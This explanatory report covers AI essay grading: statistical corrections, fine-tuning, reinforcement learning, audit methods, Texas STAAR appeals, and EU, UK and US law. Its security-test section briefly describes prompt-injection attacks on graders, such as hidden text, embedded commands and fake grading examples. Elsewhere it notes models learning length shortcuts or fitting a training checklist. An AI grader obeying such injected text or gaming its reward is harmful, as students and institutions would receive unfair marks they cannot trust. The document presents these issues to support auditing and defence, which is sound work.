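Suppose human marks average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, and the model's marks also average 60 but have a standard deviation of 6. A model mark of 69 is 9 above the average, so it becomes 60 + (10 / 6) × 9 = 75, and a mark of 54 becomes 50.

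Stretching the marks leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't help the model recognise better work. It also magnifies random errors. If chance could have moved the 69 by 3 marks, to 66 or 72, it could have moved the rescaled mark by 5, to 70 or 80.

The next table extends the example to a whole year group, assuming that model and human marks correlate at 0.6 and that the human marks are right.

| | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
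|---|---|---|
| Average model mark for students who deserve 80 | 67 | 72 |
| Average model mark for students who deserve 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Random variation around these averages (standard deviation) | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Error over all students (root mean square) | 8.0 | 8.9 |

Rescaling helps the best students, whose marks are no longer so far below what they deserve, but it hurts students in the middle, whose marks were right on average and now vary more. With these spreads, it reduces the overall error only if the correlation is above 0.8. In the British psychology study the correlation was between 0.39 and 0.68, so rescaling would probably have increased the overall error.

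Rescaling also magnifies bias. If the model takes 1.2 marks off essays written in a dialect, rescaling raises the penalty to 2 marks. The human averages must come from a representative sample of the students whose work the model is grading. If a school gave every class the same average and spread, students in a strong class would lose marks.

### Panels of models

Averaging the marks of several models cancels errors that the models make independently, but not errors they share. Suppose the errors of each of four models have a standard deviation of 8 marks. If the errors are independent, the average of the four has an error of 8 / √4 = 4. For k models whose errors correlate at r, the formula is:

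error of the average = error of one model × √(r + (1 − r) / k)

With a correlation of 0.5, four models have an error of 6.3, and no number of models can bring it below 5.7.

The Durham results show the limits of averaging. On university exam questions, the average grade from the five models was off by 21.6% of the available marks, while Claude Opus 4.5 alone was off by 20.2%. When the models were given false solutions, Gemini 3 Pro's error was ten percentage points smaller than the error of the average grade. Averaging did not protect against the false solutions because every model had received the same one.

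When models differ in severity, their average can also be worse than the best model alone. On the essays without guidance, Grok 4.1 did better alone than when averaged with more severe models. A school should correct each model's severity before averaging the marks. This correction doesn't remove biases the models share, such as a preference for model-written text.

### Fine-tuning on human marks

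Fine-tuning changes the model itself. For each of hundreds or thousands of essays, the model assigns a probability to every possible mark, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the mark a human gave more probable.

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on part of a public collection of about 13,000 American school essays. On the remaining essays, its quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), a measure of agreement with human scores, was 0.784. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max reached between 0.43 and 0.51 with prompting alone. But the training and test essays answered the same eight questions, so the result doesn't show how well the trained model would mark essays on a new question. The organizers of a national exam with thousands of answers to one question could use such training more easily than a teacher who sets a new essay each week.

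Fine-tuning helps less with fewer essays and noisier marks. *A Unified Framework to Elicit Structured Feedback for Interpretable Multi-Trait Essay Scoring* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used 951 essays by Chinese primary school pupils. The QWK between two experts' marks was only 0.57. Fine-tuning on the marks raised the QWK of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.235 to 0.432.

A model trained on human marks can be more consistent than any of its markers and still be as biased as they are. If a tired marker gives one essay too low a mark, nothing in the text predicts the error, and over many essays such errors tend to cancel out. But if the markers regularly take a point off for dialect, a model that does the same will predict their marks better, so training reinforces the habit.

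A model can also learn a shortcut, such as marking by length. In Eedi's *AI in Education #1*, Christodoulou says she would prefer a model with 80% agreement that doesn't mark by length to one with 95% agreement that does, because the second would get worse as soon as people noticed the shortcut. The best protection against this is to improve the human marks before training.

### Reinforcement learning

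In reinforcement learning, the model writes several assessments of the same essay, and an algorithm makes the better ones more likely. Jin and colleagues calculate the reward for each mark as follows:

reward = −(distance from the human mark) / (0.1 × range of the scale)

A scale from 1 to 6 has a range of 5, so each mark of error lowers the reward by 2 points. Suppose the human mark is 4 and the model's four attempts give 3, 4, 4 and 6. The rewards are −2, 0, 0 and −4, which average −1.5. The algorithm makes the two attempts that gave a 4 more likely and the others less likely. Unlike in fine-tuning, nobody has to supply the reasoning that leads to the mark.

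The table shows the results of both studies, with human agreement for comparison.

| | American essays, Qwen3.5-9B | Chinese essays, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on marks alone | 0.784 | 0.432 |
| Fine-tuning on comments and marks | Not tested | 0.528 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.802 | 0.579 |
| Human markers | 0.805 | 0.57 |

The trained models may still grade less well than people. In the Chinese study, the human figure covers all the essays, but the model was tested only on about 95 essays on which both experts had given the same overall mark. Such essays are probably easier to mark.

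Yang and colleagues raised QWK further, to 0.656, by adding a smaller model's rough estimate of the mark to the prompt. A random estimate lowered it to 0.502. Like the models that saw an earlier mark for the same work, this grader relies on the number it receives, whether or not it is accurate.

Rewarding a model only for its marks during training can make its written comments worse. Jin and colleagues checked comments with 166 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they cited evidence from the essay. The comments passed 70% of the checks before training and 56% after it. When the researchers also rewarded good comments, the comments passed 84% and the marks stayed as accurate. The training used the same checklist as the test, so some of the gain may come from the model learning to satisfy the checklist. But an expert who compared 43 pairs of comments agreed with the checklist on 40.

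In the same study, a model trained to give a mark without comments was almost exactly as accurate as one that wrote comments first. In the Chinese study, learning to write comments first did help. But Gemini 3 had written the training comments after seeing the human marks, so the model learned from justifications of marks already given.

Reinforcement learning teaches a model the same biases as fine-tuning when the reward depends on human marks. Mathematics offers a better target, because software or an expert can often check whether a step is correct. *VEHME* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a grader of handwritten mathematics, partly by rewarding it for finding where the student went wrong. For written arguments, researchers could plant a flaw in one of two identical texts and reward the model for choosing the one without it, so that the correct verdict doesn't depend on a marker's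 taste.

### Training a model to ignore order and wording

Developers can also train a model to give the same verdict when something irrelevant changes. To reduce position bias, they show it each pair of essays in both orders and reward it for choosing the same essay both times. Position then doesn't predict the right answer, so a habit of choosing the first essay earns no reward on average. Developers also need to label each pair with the correct verdict, because rewarding consistency alone would also reward a model that always chose the shorter essay.

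The same method can use two versions of one essay, such as an original and a paraphrase, or a standard English version and a dialect version. The model has to give both the same mark for content. If the human marks penalize dialect, the developers must replace them with one corrected mark for both versions. Otherwise, training the model to match the human marks will conflict with training it to mark both versions the same.

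This kind of training depends on pairs whose two versions deserve the same mark. If a paraphrase makes a muddled argument clearer, the model learns to ignore a real difference. Training that works for one kind of change also may not work for another. An attempt to train a small model to rate tweets equally in two dialects had mixed results. In a language test, a paraphrase changes the skill being tested, so developers should use such pairs only to train the content mark and let the language mark differ.

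## How can a grader be audited?

A new prompt or more training can improve a grader on one kind of work and make it worse on another, so an institution has to audit the version it will actually use. An audit is a planned test in which the auditor compares the grader's marks with independent human marks, changes one feature of a submission at a time to see whether the mark changes, compares marks across groups of students, and tries to manipulate the grader. The auditor repeats at least part of the audit after each model update.

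The audit has to cover the exact model version, the prompt, the rubric, the settings and the software that extracts text from files. The auditor should also write down the tests and the thresholds for passing them before seeing any results. Otherwise the auditor may be tempted to choose thresholds that the grader happens to meet.

### Checking against human marks

The auditor starts with a random sample of real submissions from the exam in question. At least two people mark each one, without seeing the grader's mark or each other's. Comparing the human marks shows how closely people agree, which is the fairest standard for the grader. Submissions used to adjust the grader's prompt can't also be used to test it.

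Texas does something similar with STAAR, its state school tests. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how an automated engine scored 9.7 million written answers in reading and language arts. Human scorers graded a random sample of about 10% of the answers without seeing the engine's scores. They also received answers that the engine flagged as unusual or low-confidence. Only the random sample shows how accurate the engine is overall, because the other answers were chosen for being harder to score.

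The best-known limits for such a comparison come from Williamson, Xi and Breyer (2012), in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*. Testing organisations commonly use them in this form:

| Measure | Limit |
|---|---|
| Agreement with human marks (QWK or correlation) | At least 0.70 |
| Loss of agreement compared with two people | Less than 0.10 |
| Difference between the average marks | Less than 0.15 standard deviations |

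For example, if two people reach a QWK of 0.85, the grader must exceed 0.75. If human marks have a standard deviation of 10, the grader's average must be within 1.5 marks of the human average. A correlation of 0.70 is the threshold because a grader at that level accounts for about half of the variation in human marks (0.7² = 0.49).

Texas uses these limits, along with one on exact matches. On the random sample, the engine met them for every question, and its QWK on essays was between 0.81 and 0.92. But these figures leave out answers that the software automatically gave a zero. On the grade 3 essay, 9.6% of answers got a zero for having eight words or fewer, and 5.4% for mostly copying the test's text. No person scored these answers, so the agreement figures are no evidence that the zeros are right, though most of them probably are.

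The limits also have weaknesses of their own. The limit on lost agreement means little when people disagree with each other. On the Durham physics essays, where pairs of human markers correlated at only 0.054, a grader that gave random marks would have passed it. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, raise a different problem. They compare a grader with the average mark that many human readers would give:

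PRMSE = 1 − (grader's mean squared error) / (variance of those average marks)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the grader does no better than giving everyone the same average mark. One test question had a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in average marks, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile if they describe the same answers, so the low PRMSE may be due to how it was estimated. Noisy human marks don't lower PRMSE, but calculating it requires some answers with two human marks, and there is no accepted threshold for it.

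### How large a sample?

A grader's average severity is often easy to detect. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (April 2026) measured how many human-marked essays are needed to detect it. For each combination of model, prompt, criterion and part of the data, the researchers started with five essays and added five at a time until the 95% confidence interval for the grader's average bias no longer included zero.

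| Essays | Median number needed | Enough for 90% of combinations | Highest number needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| American school essays | 10 | 176 | 1,460 |
| Essays by English learners | 5 | 5 | 85 |
| Essays by students of English as a foreign language | 5 | 176 | 650 |

In two of the 200 combinations, even the full collection was too small to show the bias. The number of essays needed depends mainly on the size of the bias. Twenty American essays were enough to show Llama 3.1 70B's bias of 0.39 points with the short prompt. Showing its bias of 0.05 points with the full rubric took 515 essays in one part of the collection and 1,460 in the other.

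These numbers are too optimistic for planning an audit. Confidence intervals based on five essays tend to be too narrow, and the researchers stopped at the first sample that showed a bias, so another sample of the same size could easily miss it. The method also tests only whether the bias differs from zero, while a school needs to know whether it is large enough to matter.

### Severity and halo

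*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) is the most thorough recent audit. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen marked 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 American school essays. Each model marked each of its essays three times.

The models differed greatly in severity. On the Brazilian essays, Llama 3.3 70B gave marks that were on average 30 points higher than the human marks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave marks that were 189 points lower. Yet their correlations with the human marks were similar, at 0.50 and 0.53. A school that chose between them by correlation alone would not notice the 219-point difference in their average marks. On the American essays, two trained people differed in average severity by about 1% of the scale, while the models differed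 by 15% to 33%.

None of the twelve models met Williamson, Xi and Breyer's limits on the Brazilian essays. The highest correlation with human marks was 0.56, below the required 0.70, and only Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had an average within 0.15 standard deviations (about 27 points) of the human average. But the 0.70 limit is sometimes too strict. On the four sets of American essays, two trained people's marks correlated at 0.62 to 0.77. On the set with the lowest figure, the best model reached 0.69, which is higher than the correlation between the two people but still below the limit.

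An audit should also count wrong decisions, because these affect students more than an average error does. Judged against the human marks, with a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays. After a correction based on 100 human-marked essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%. Some of these errors may be the human marker's, since each Brazilian essay has only one mark, of unknown reliability. For one set of American essays that two people had marked, Sunkavalli used one person's marks as the standard. The other person wrongly failed 4% of the essays, while the models, without correction, wrongly failed between 11% and 86%.

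If two people mark each essay, an institution can also test for central tendency without being misled by marks that are high or low by luck. Sunkavalli grouped the American essays by one person's marks and compared the models' marks with the other person's. The models' marks were too close to the middle on two sets of essays but not on a third, and the pattern was reversed on the fourth. An institution therefore has to run the test on its own exam.

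A halo effect occurs when one impression influences the marks on every criterion, for example when a marker who likes an essay's style also gives it too much for argument. Good essays tend to be good in several ways, so high marks on every criterion don't prove a halo. Sunkavalli estimated what each mark should be from the essay's overall quality, the criterion's difficulty and the marker's severity. If the gaps between the actual and estimated marks rise and fall together across criteria, that suggests a halo.

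In the planned comparison, the models seemed to have a stronger halo than people, with an average correlation of 0.26 against 0.15. But the model figure came from Brazilian essays and the human figure from American ones. When Sunkavalli compared models and people on the same American essays, the result reversed:

| Essays | Models (median) | Two human markers |
|---|---|---|
| American set 7 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
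| American set 8 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The human marks are the same as in the first comparison, but the human figures are higher here because the estimate depends on which markers the calculation includes. Sunkavalli therefore treats the question as open. For a school, reducing the halo matters more than this comparison. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16 when six of the models scored each criterion in a separate request, which supports the Estonian researchers' decision to ask about one criterion at a time.

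### Matched pairs and groups of students

An auditor needs matched-pair tests to find out what the grader is responding to, because agreement with human marks doesn't show this. In these tests, the grader marks both the original submission and a copy with one change, such as added padding, a different name, a dialect version or a chatbot's rewording. If the grader compares submissions in pairs, the auditor also swaps their order. Grading some unchanged copies twice shows how much the marks vary when nothing has changed.

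Matched pairs need far fewer essays than a comparison of two groups. Suppose an auditor wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations, at the usual 5% significance level. The formulas are:

essays per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

matched pairs = 2 × (1 − r) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1²

The auditor needs about 157 pairs if r, the correlation between the marks of the two versions, is 0.9, and about 785 if it is 0.5. A high correlation reduces the number because strong essays get high marks in both versions, so differences in quality between essays mostly cancel out. The test needs no human marks, but people have to check that the change did not alter the content.

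A matched-pair test covers only the features the auditor thinks of changing, but comparing groups of students can reveal an unfair pattern nobody expected. The auditor subtracts the human mark from the grader's mark for each submission, then compares the average difference between groups. Comparing the grader's marks alone would not work, since the groups' work may differ in quality. The human marks must also be free of the same bias, or it will not show up in the difference.

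The Texas report compares the engine with human scorers for boys and girls, for Black, Latino and White students, and for economically disadvantaged students and English learners. For every group, the engine's average essay score was within 0.04 standard deviations of the human average. One short-answer question fell outside a limit for boys, and one did for English learners. Every group had at least 3,682 answers to each question, so the state could detect quite small differences. A school with 100 essays per group can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is four marks if the standard deviation is 10 marks. Schools that use the same grader can pool their results, or rely more on matched pairs.

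An auditor who compares many groups on many questions will find some differences by chance. If there are no real differences, 20 tests at the 5% level will produce one false alarm on average. The auditor should therefore check any surprising result on new essays before the institution changes anything.

### Security tests

To test security, the auditor inserts instructions to the grader into copies of real submissions and compares their marks with those of the originals. The altered copies should include visible commands, hidden text and fake grading examples, in the file formats students use. The auditor should also write new attacks, since filters can miss unfamiliar ones. The test should include honest essays about prompt injection to check whether the filter wrongly flags them.

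A grader that passes such a test may still be vulnerable. If none of 100 attacks works, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%, because at that rate all 100 would fail about 5% of the time. A student may also invent an attack that the auditor didn't try.

### When the model changes

An audit applies to one version of a model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the same Brazilian essays, and the average mark changed each time:

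| Change | Shift in average mark, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two exams, its students' marks would fall by 133 points with no change in their writing. Newer versions were not consistently better. The newer version of Nova gave marks closer to the human average, but Sonnet 4.6's marks were further from it than Sonnet 4.5's.

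Version changes also altered agreement, measured by QWK, in four of the five cases, though Sunkavalli had expected them to alter only severity. But QWK doesn't show whether the new version is harsher or more generous, which the school needs to know to correct the marks.

A simple way to monitor a grader is to keep a fixed set of essays and have each new version mark them. With 20 essays, the chance of detecting the change was at least 86% for four of the five pairs of versions. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, took about 100 essays. These small sets are enough because both versions mark the same essays, as in a matched-pair test. Detecting a change requires no new human marks, but finding out which version is more accurate does. After a large change, the institution should also repeat the matched-pair and security tests, since a model can become fairer in severity and easier to manipulate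 at the same time.

The school should choose a dated version of the model if the provider offers one, and run the monitor on a schedule even when nobody has announced an update. A provider can change the model behind a name, or withdraw the model. Sonnet 4, for example, became unavailable to Sunkavalli halfway through the study.

Students' answers can change too, so Texas checks the engine's agreement with human scorers every day during the test. It also retrains the engine on human-scored answers from the current test and then rescores every answer with it.

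### What do appeals show?

Appeals also provide evidence about errors, but that evidence is distorted. Texas school districts can ask for people to rescore written answers. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. The 2026 reviews raised more than 13,300 scores, of which 58% had originally come from the computer and 42% from people.

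The engine measures features such as spelling, sentence structure and meaning, and predicts the score a person would give. It is not a generative model like ChatGPT. State officials also point out that it doesn't "learn" from one response to the next, which is equally true of a language model that grades each answer in a fresh session. The Texas figures are useful here as evidence about appeals, but they don't measure how accurately language models grade.

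The reviews raised about 21% of the scores that districts questioned, but this is not the engine's error rate. Districts choose which answers to send and, according to the state's guide *Reporting Events*, pay $50 when a score doesn't improve, so they have a reason to send the answers whose scores are most likely to rise. The News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that the state doesn't let a rescore lower a mark, so the figure leaves out every score that was too high. A higher second score also doesn't prove that the original was wrong when two people can reasonably disagree about an answer.

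The 58% also doesn't show whether the engine or people make more mistakes. In 2024, the engine alone decided about 72% of the scores. If the share was similar in 2026, answers that people had graded were roughly twice as likely to have their scores raised. But people get the answers that are hard for the engine, so the higher rate doesn't show that they are worse graders. A proper comparison would need the number of requests for each kind of first grader.

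The state emphasises a much lower figure. *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026) reports that more than 3.2 million students took the reading tests and fewer than 0.5% of their open-ended answers got a new score. This isn't an error rate either, since nobody appealed most of the answers. The random sample is better evidence. In 2024, on scales of 0 to 4 and 0 to 6, the engine and the human scorers differed by at least two points on 7% to 13% of essays, depending on the grade and the criterion. These percentages measure disagreement, some of which comes from the human scorers.

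Appeals also help only the students whose districts ask. Since December 2025, Texas has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This is fairer because it doesn't depend on a district's money or knowledge of the system. But it doesn't find students who just reached a level because their score was too high.

The problem can also lie outside the grader. In September 2026, about 27,200 Texas students got extra credit after experts reviewed their answers, each of which was a number, word or phrase. *11 Texas districts, campuses to see A-F ratings increase* (Menchaca, 2026) reports that the engine had graded none of these answers. An audit should therefore include the answer key and the people who apply it.

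### Who should audit, and what should they publish?

The institution that uses the grader should run the comparison with human marks, because it has the students' work and is responsible for the results. But it also chose the grader and may want it to pass. The company that sells the grader has an even stronger interest in its passing. In Texas, the technical report documents the methods of Cambium, which built the engine. An outside body, such as an exam regulator or a university team, should approve the limits in advance, draw the sample and run the security tests. People who know the students' dialects should check the matched pairs.

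Cost is not a good reason to skip an audit. Sunkavalli's 110,571 requests cost about $460. Human marking is the expensive part, but a school can reuse a well-marked set of essays to test every new version of the grader, as long as it keeps them out of the prompts and training data.

The published report should give the model version, the prompt, the rubric and the limits that the auditor fixed in advance. For the comparison with human marks, readers need to know how the auditor chose the sample, how closely two human markers agreed, and how many students would fall on the wrong side of each grade boundary. The report should give the results and the number of students for each group, and include the tests that the grader failed. It should state which answers the figures leave out, such as automatic zeros. An institution can hold back the details of a successful attack until it has fixed the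 weakness, but should publish how often attacks worked.

Readers should be able to confirm that the auditor fixed the plan in advance. Sunkavalli uploaded the plan to a public site only after collecting the data, so readers must rely on the author's own records to know when it was written. Registering the plan with an outside body before collecting the data would remove this doubt.

Even a careful audit can't prove that an individual student's mark is right, because it measures error rates in a sample, and a student with an unusual essay may be unlike anyone in it. Agreement with human marks can't establish validity either. Williamson, Xi and Breyer also ask for evidence that the three numerical limits don't provide. It should show that the scoring suits the purpose of the test, that scores relate to independent measures of the same skill, that the results hold for other tasks, and that the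 consequences for students are acceptable.

An audit before launch relies on essays by students who expected a human reader. Once students know that a model marks their work, they may write longer sentences or copy a chatbot's style because they think it will raise their marks. Their marks could then rise even if their writing doesn't improve. To detect this, the institution has to keep sending a random sample of new work to human markers for as long as it uses the grader.

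## What do the law and institutions require?

A grading model can pass an audit and still be unlawful to use without a person involved. European Union law classes models that mark exams, select students or screen job applicants as high-risk, although most of the resulting duties start only in December 2027. Data protection and discrimination law already apply. England's exam regulator does not let AI alone decide a mark in the qualifications it regulates. Universities have more freedom, but letting a model mark students' work could weaken a legal protection they rely on when students complain.

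### What counts as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 permits high-risk systems but sets extra requirements for them. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who gets into a school or university, evaluating learning outcomes, filtering job applications, and evaluating job candidates.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguishes marks that count from feedback that only helps a student improve. A system is high-risk if its output contributes to a final grade or qualification, even through an intermediate grade. The table shows how the draft treats some typical uses.

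| Use | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Proposing marks for a quiz that counts towards a final grade | Yes |
| Writing end-of-unit reports that the teacher later uses for grades | Yes |
| Giving feedback on pronunciation that teachers don't use for grades | No |
| Checking homework for plagiarism | No |
| Averaging the marks a student already has | Exempt, as a narrow procedural task |
| Finding unusual patterns in teachers' past marking | Exempt, if a person investigates them |

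Some of these distinctions are odd. Software that detects cheating during an exam is classed as high-risk but a plagiarism check on homework is not, although a false accusation can do as much harm in either case.

Human involvement is one of the duties for a high-risk system, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, so adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of that category. Even using a model only to check human markers may be high-risk. If the model marks every essay in parallel and triggers a second reading when its mark differs from the human marker's, it assesses each student's work before the mark is final, which goes further than looking for patterns in past marking. The exemptions also never apply to a system that profiles people, meaning that it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, and the Commission expects that education systems on the list will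 often do this.

Many teachers use an ordinary chatbot instead of exam software. The general part of the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats such a chatbot as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost any purpose and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the maker does exclude these uses and a school sets up the chatbot to mark exams anyway, the school may take on the maker's legal duties, which few schools could meet.

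The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026.

### Duties and dates

The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and accuracy. For grading software, the provider does this check itself. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a copy of part of the Act, also lists duties to keep the system's logs, register it and correct faults.

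A school or employer that uses the system must follow the provider's instructions. The Act, as reproduced in Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*, also requires it to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The law firm Taylor Wessing adds that deployers must tell people when they use high-risk AI in decisions about them. A student or applicant would therefore know about the AI's role and could question it.

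Karjus and colleagues conclude that national exam boards in the EU can't fully automate high-stakes grading, and that trained assessors must keep responsibility for the final scores. This is a sensible policy, but the AI Act is worded more loosely. It requires people who can effectively oversee the system, but doesn't explicitly require a person to read every essay. An arrangement like the one in Texas, where people re-mark a sample, might satisfy the Act.

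These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. A grader on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are later copies of the same type and model. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

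Much therefore depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the underlying language model ought to count, because such updates shifted the average mark in Sunkavalli's audit. Otherwise, a company could keep selling an old product whose marks no longer resemble those it gave at launch.

One of the 2026 amendments makes audits easier. To compare a grader's errors across ethnic groups, for example, an auditor needs data that EU law protects especially strictly. The EU now lets both providers and deployers use such data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must delete the data afterwards and may not give other parties access to it. A school that wants an outside auditor may therefore have to make the group comparisons itself and pass on only the results. The amendment doesn't require schools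 to look for bias in this way.

### When a machine decides alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to grading because exam answers and examiners' comments are personal data, as the Court of Justice ruled in 2017. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rejecting a job application would usually have such an effect, and so would a mark that loses someone a university place, but a mark on a practice essay would not.

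There are exceptions when the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, put their case and contest the decision. Consent is a doubtful basis when an exam is compulsory, because students can't consent freely if they can't refuse.

A mark covered by Article 22 is still covered if a person approves it without looking at the work. Guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data and to have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, holding that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew strongly on it. By analogy, a university whose staff nearly always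 adopt the model's mark may be making automated decisions, whatever its policy calls them. In an arrangement like the Texan one, the students outside the human-marked sample would have the clearest case.

A student's right to an explanation rests more firmly on Article 15 than on Article 22. OPRAISE describes Article 22 as giving this right, but the article doesn't use the word "explanation". Article 15 entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. In 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means explaining to the person, in terms they can understand, how the system actually used their data to reach the result. A language model's written justification may not meet this standard, because it is not a reliable record of how the model arrived at the mark.

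British law now differs because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. Under the new rules, which took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally make significant decisions by automated means alone, without needing one of the old exceptions. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved.

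British data protection law still sets stricter limits on decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. These limits could matter in admissions and hiring, because personal statements and resumes often mention an illness or a religion. For an ordinary essay, though, the law would allow a university to let a model mark alone and have a person review the mark only if the student objects. This safeguard would do little for students who don't know they can object or are afraid to.

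### Discrimination law

Discrimination law applies whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Under the UK's Equality Act 2010, a practice that treats everyone alike can still be unlawful if it puts people of one race, sex or other protected group at a particular disadvantage. The institution then has to show that the practice is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Race includes national origin, so a university whose grader marked down non-native phrasing in a history exam might find the practice hard to justify. The Act also requires reasonable adjustments for disabled students, so the grader's instructions must include any adjustment that affects marking.

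*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading US case on automated hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday after more than 100 unsuccessful applications to employers that used its screening tools. In 2024 a federal court in California allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it provisionally allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. The court did not decide whether the software discriminated, but its rulings mean that a company selling a screening tool may be held liable for discrimination alongside the employers that use it.

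New York City has directly regulated automated hiring tools since 2023. An employer that relies on one to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group or gives them high scores. The law doesn't require matched-pair tests.

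### What the developers allow

The companies that make the models also set conditions. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 prohibit automating high-stakes decisions in education and employment without human review. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 sets requirements for high-risk uses that directly affect consumers, including employment decisions and tests for admission, language proficiency or professional certification. For these uses, a qualified professional must review the output before it becomes final, and the organisation must disclose that it uses AI.

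These conditions are part of a contract between the developer and its customer, so a student generally can't enforce them. They also don't settle how thorough the human review must be. By the reasoning of the European Commission's draft, a general-purpose chatbot sold under a policy that allows grading with human review could itself count as high-risk under the AI Act, because the policy does not exclude grading.

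### England's exam regulator

The rules for school exams in England are stricter than data protection law. Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) explains that AI is banned as the sole marker because marking decisions require human judgment. Ofqual considers AI "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but promising for training new markers and checking the quality of human marking.

One of Ofqual's reasons is that students can appeal a mark, and a review requires someone who can explain how the mark was reached. Ofqual admits that it is still unclear what a review should involve when a machine gave the mark. The obvious answer would be for a person to mark the work afresh, which would give the student a second opinion even if nobody could explain the first mark.

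The regulator's working paper, *Principles of AI use in marking*, is more open to change. In it, Williamson accepts that there are principled arguments for AI marking under the right conditions, but finds no general case for it on current evidence. An exam board would need evidence specific to the qualification, its students and its question types, and the more the machine influences the result, the more evidence the board would need. She also warns that exams could narrow to what machines mark well, and that examiners could lose their expertise if they mark less.

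The paper states that AI as a "sole or primary marker" would not comply, which would seem to rule out the Texan arrangement as well. But it does not specify how much human involvement is enough. An exam board that had people check a third of the scripts could not be sure from these documents whether it complied.

Other institutions have written rules for using AI as an assistant. *Using AI with confidence*, a guide from the British awarding body City & Guilds, makes assessors fully accountable for their marks and feedback even when they use AI tools. The University of Birmingham's *Principles on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools to Support Grading* says that when AI supports the marking of work that counts towards a degree, examiners from outside the university should consider samples of the work and the grading decisions.

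### Academic judgment

Ofqual doesn't regulate university degrees, but universities in England and Wales have another reason to be cautious about AI marking. In *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026), published on the higher education news site Wonkhe, Jim Dickinson argues that it could expose them to complaints they can now dismiss.

Students who are unhappy with how their university handled a complaint can go to the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). Under the Higher Education Act 2004, the OIA can't consider a complaint to the extent that it concerns academic judgment, and courts have long declined to decide what mark a student deserves. A student who thinks an essay was worth 65 instead of 58 therefore has nowhere outside the university to take that disagreement.

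Dickinson argues that this protection depends on expertise. The OIA defines academic judgment as a judgment on a matter where an academic expert's opinion is essential, and a decision doesn't qualify merely because an academic made it. The OIA can examine the facts of a case and whether the procedure was fair. Whether an expert formed any view of the essay is a question of fact, so a student could complain that no expert did without disputing the mark.

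In one OIA case, an MBA student complained that AI had written the feedback on a dissertation. The university denied it, and the OIA found it reasonable to trust the marker's account over the result of an AI detector. A marker can no longer give the same account if the university's official procedure has a model mark first.

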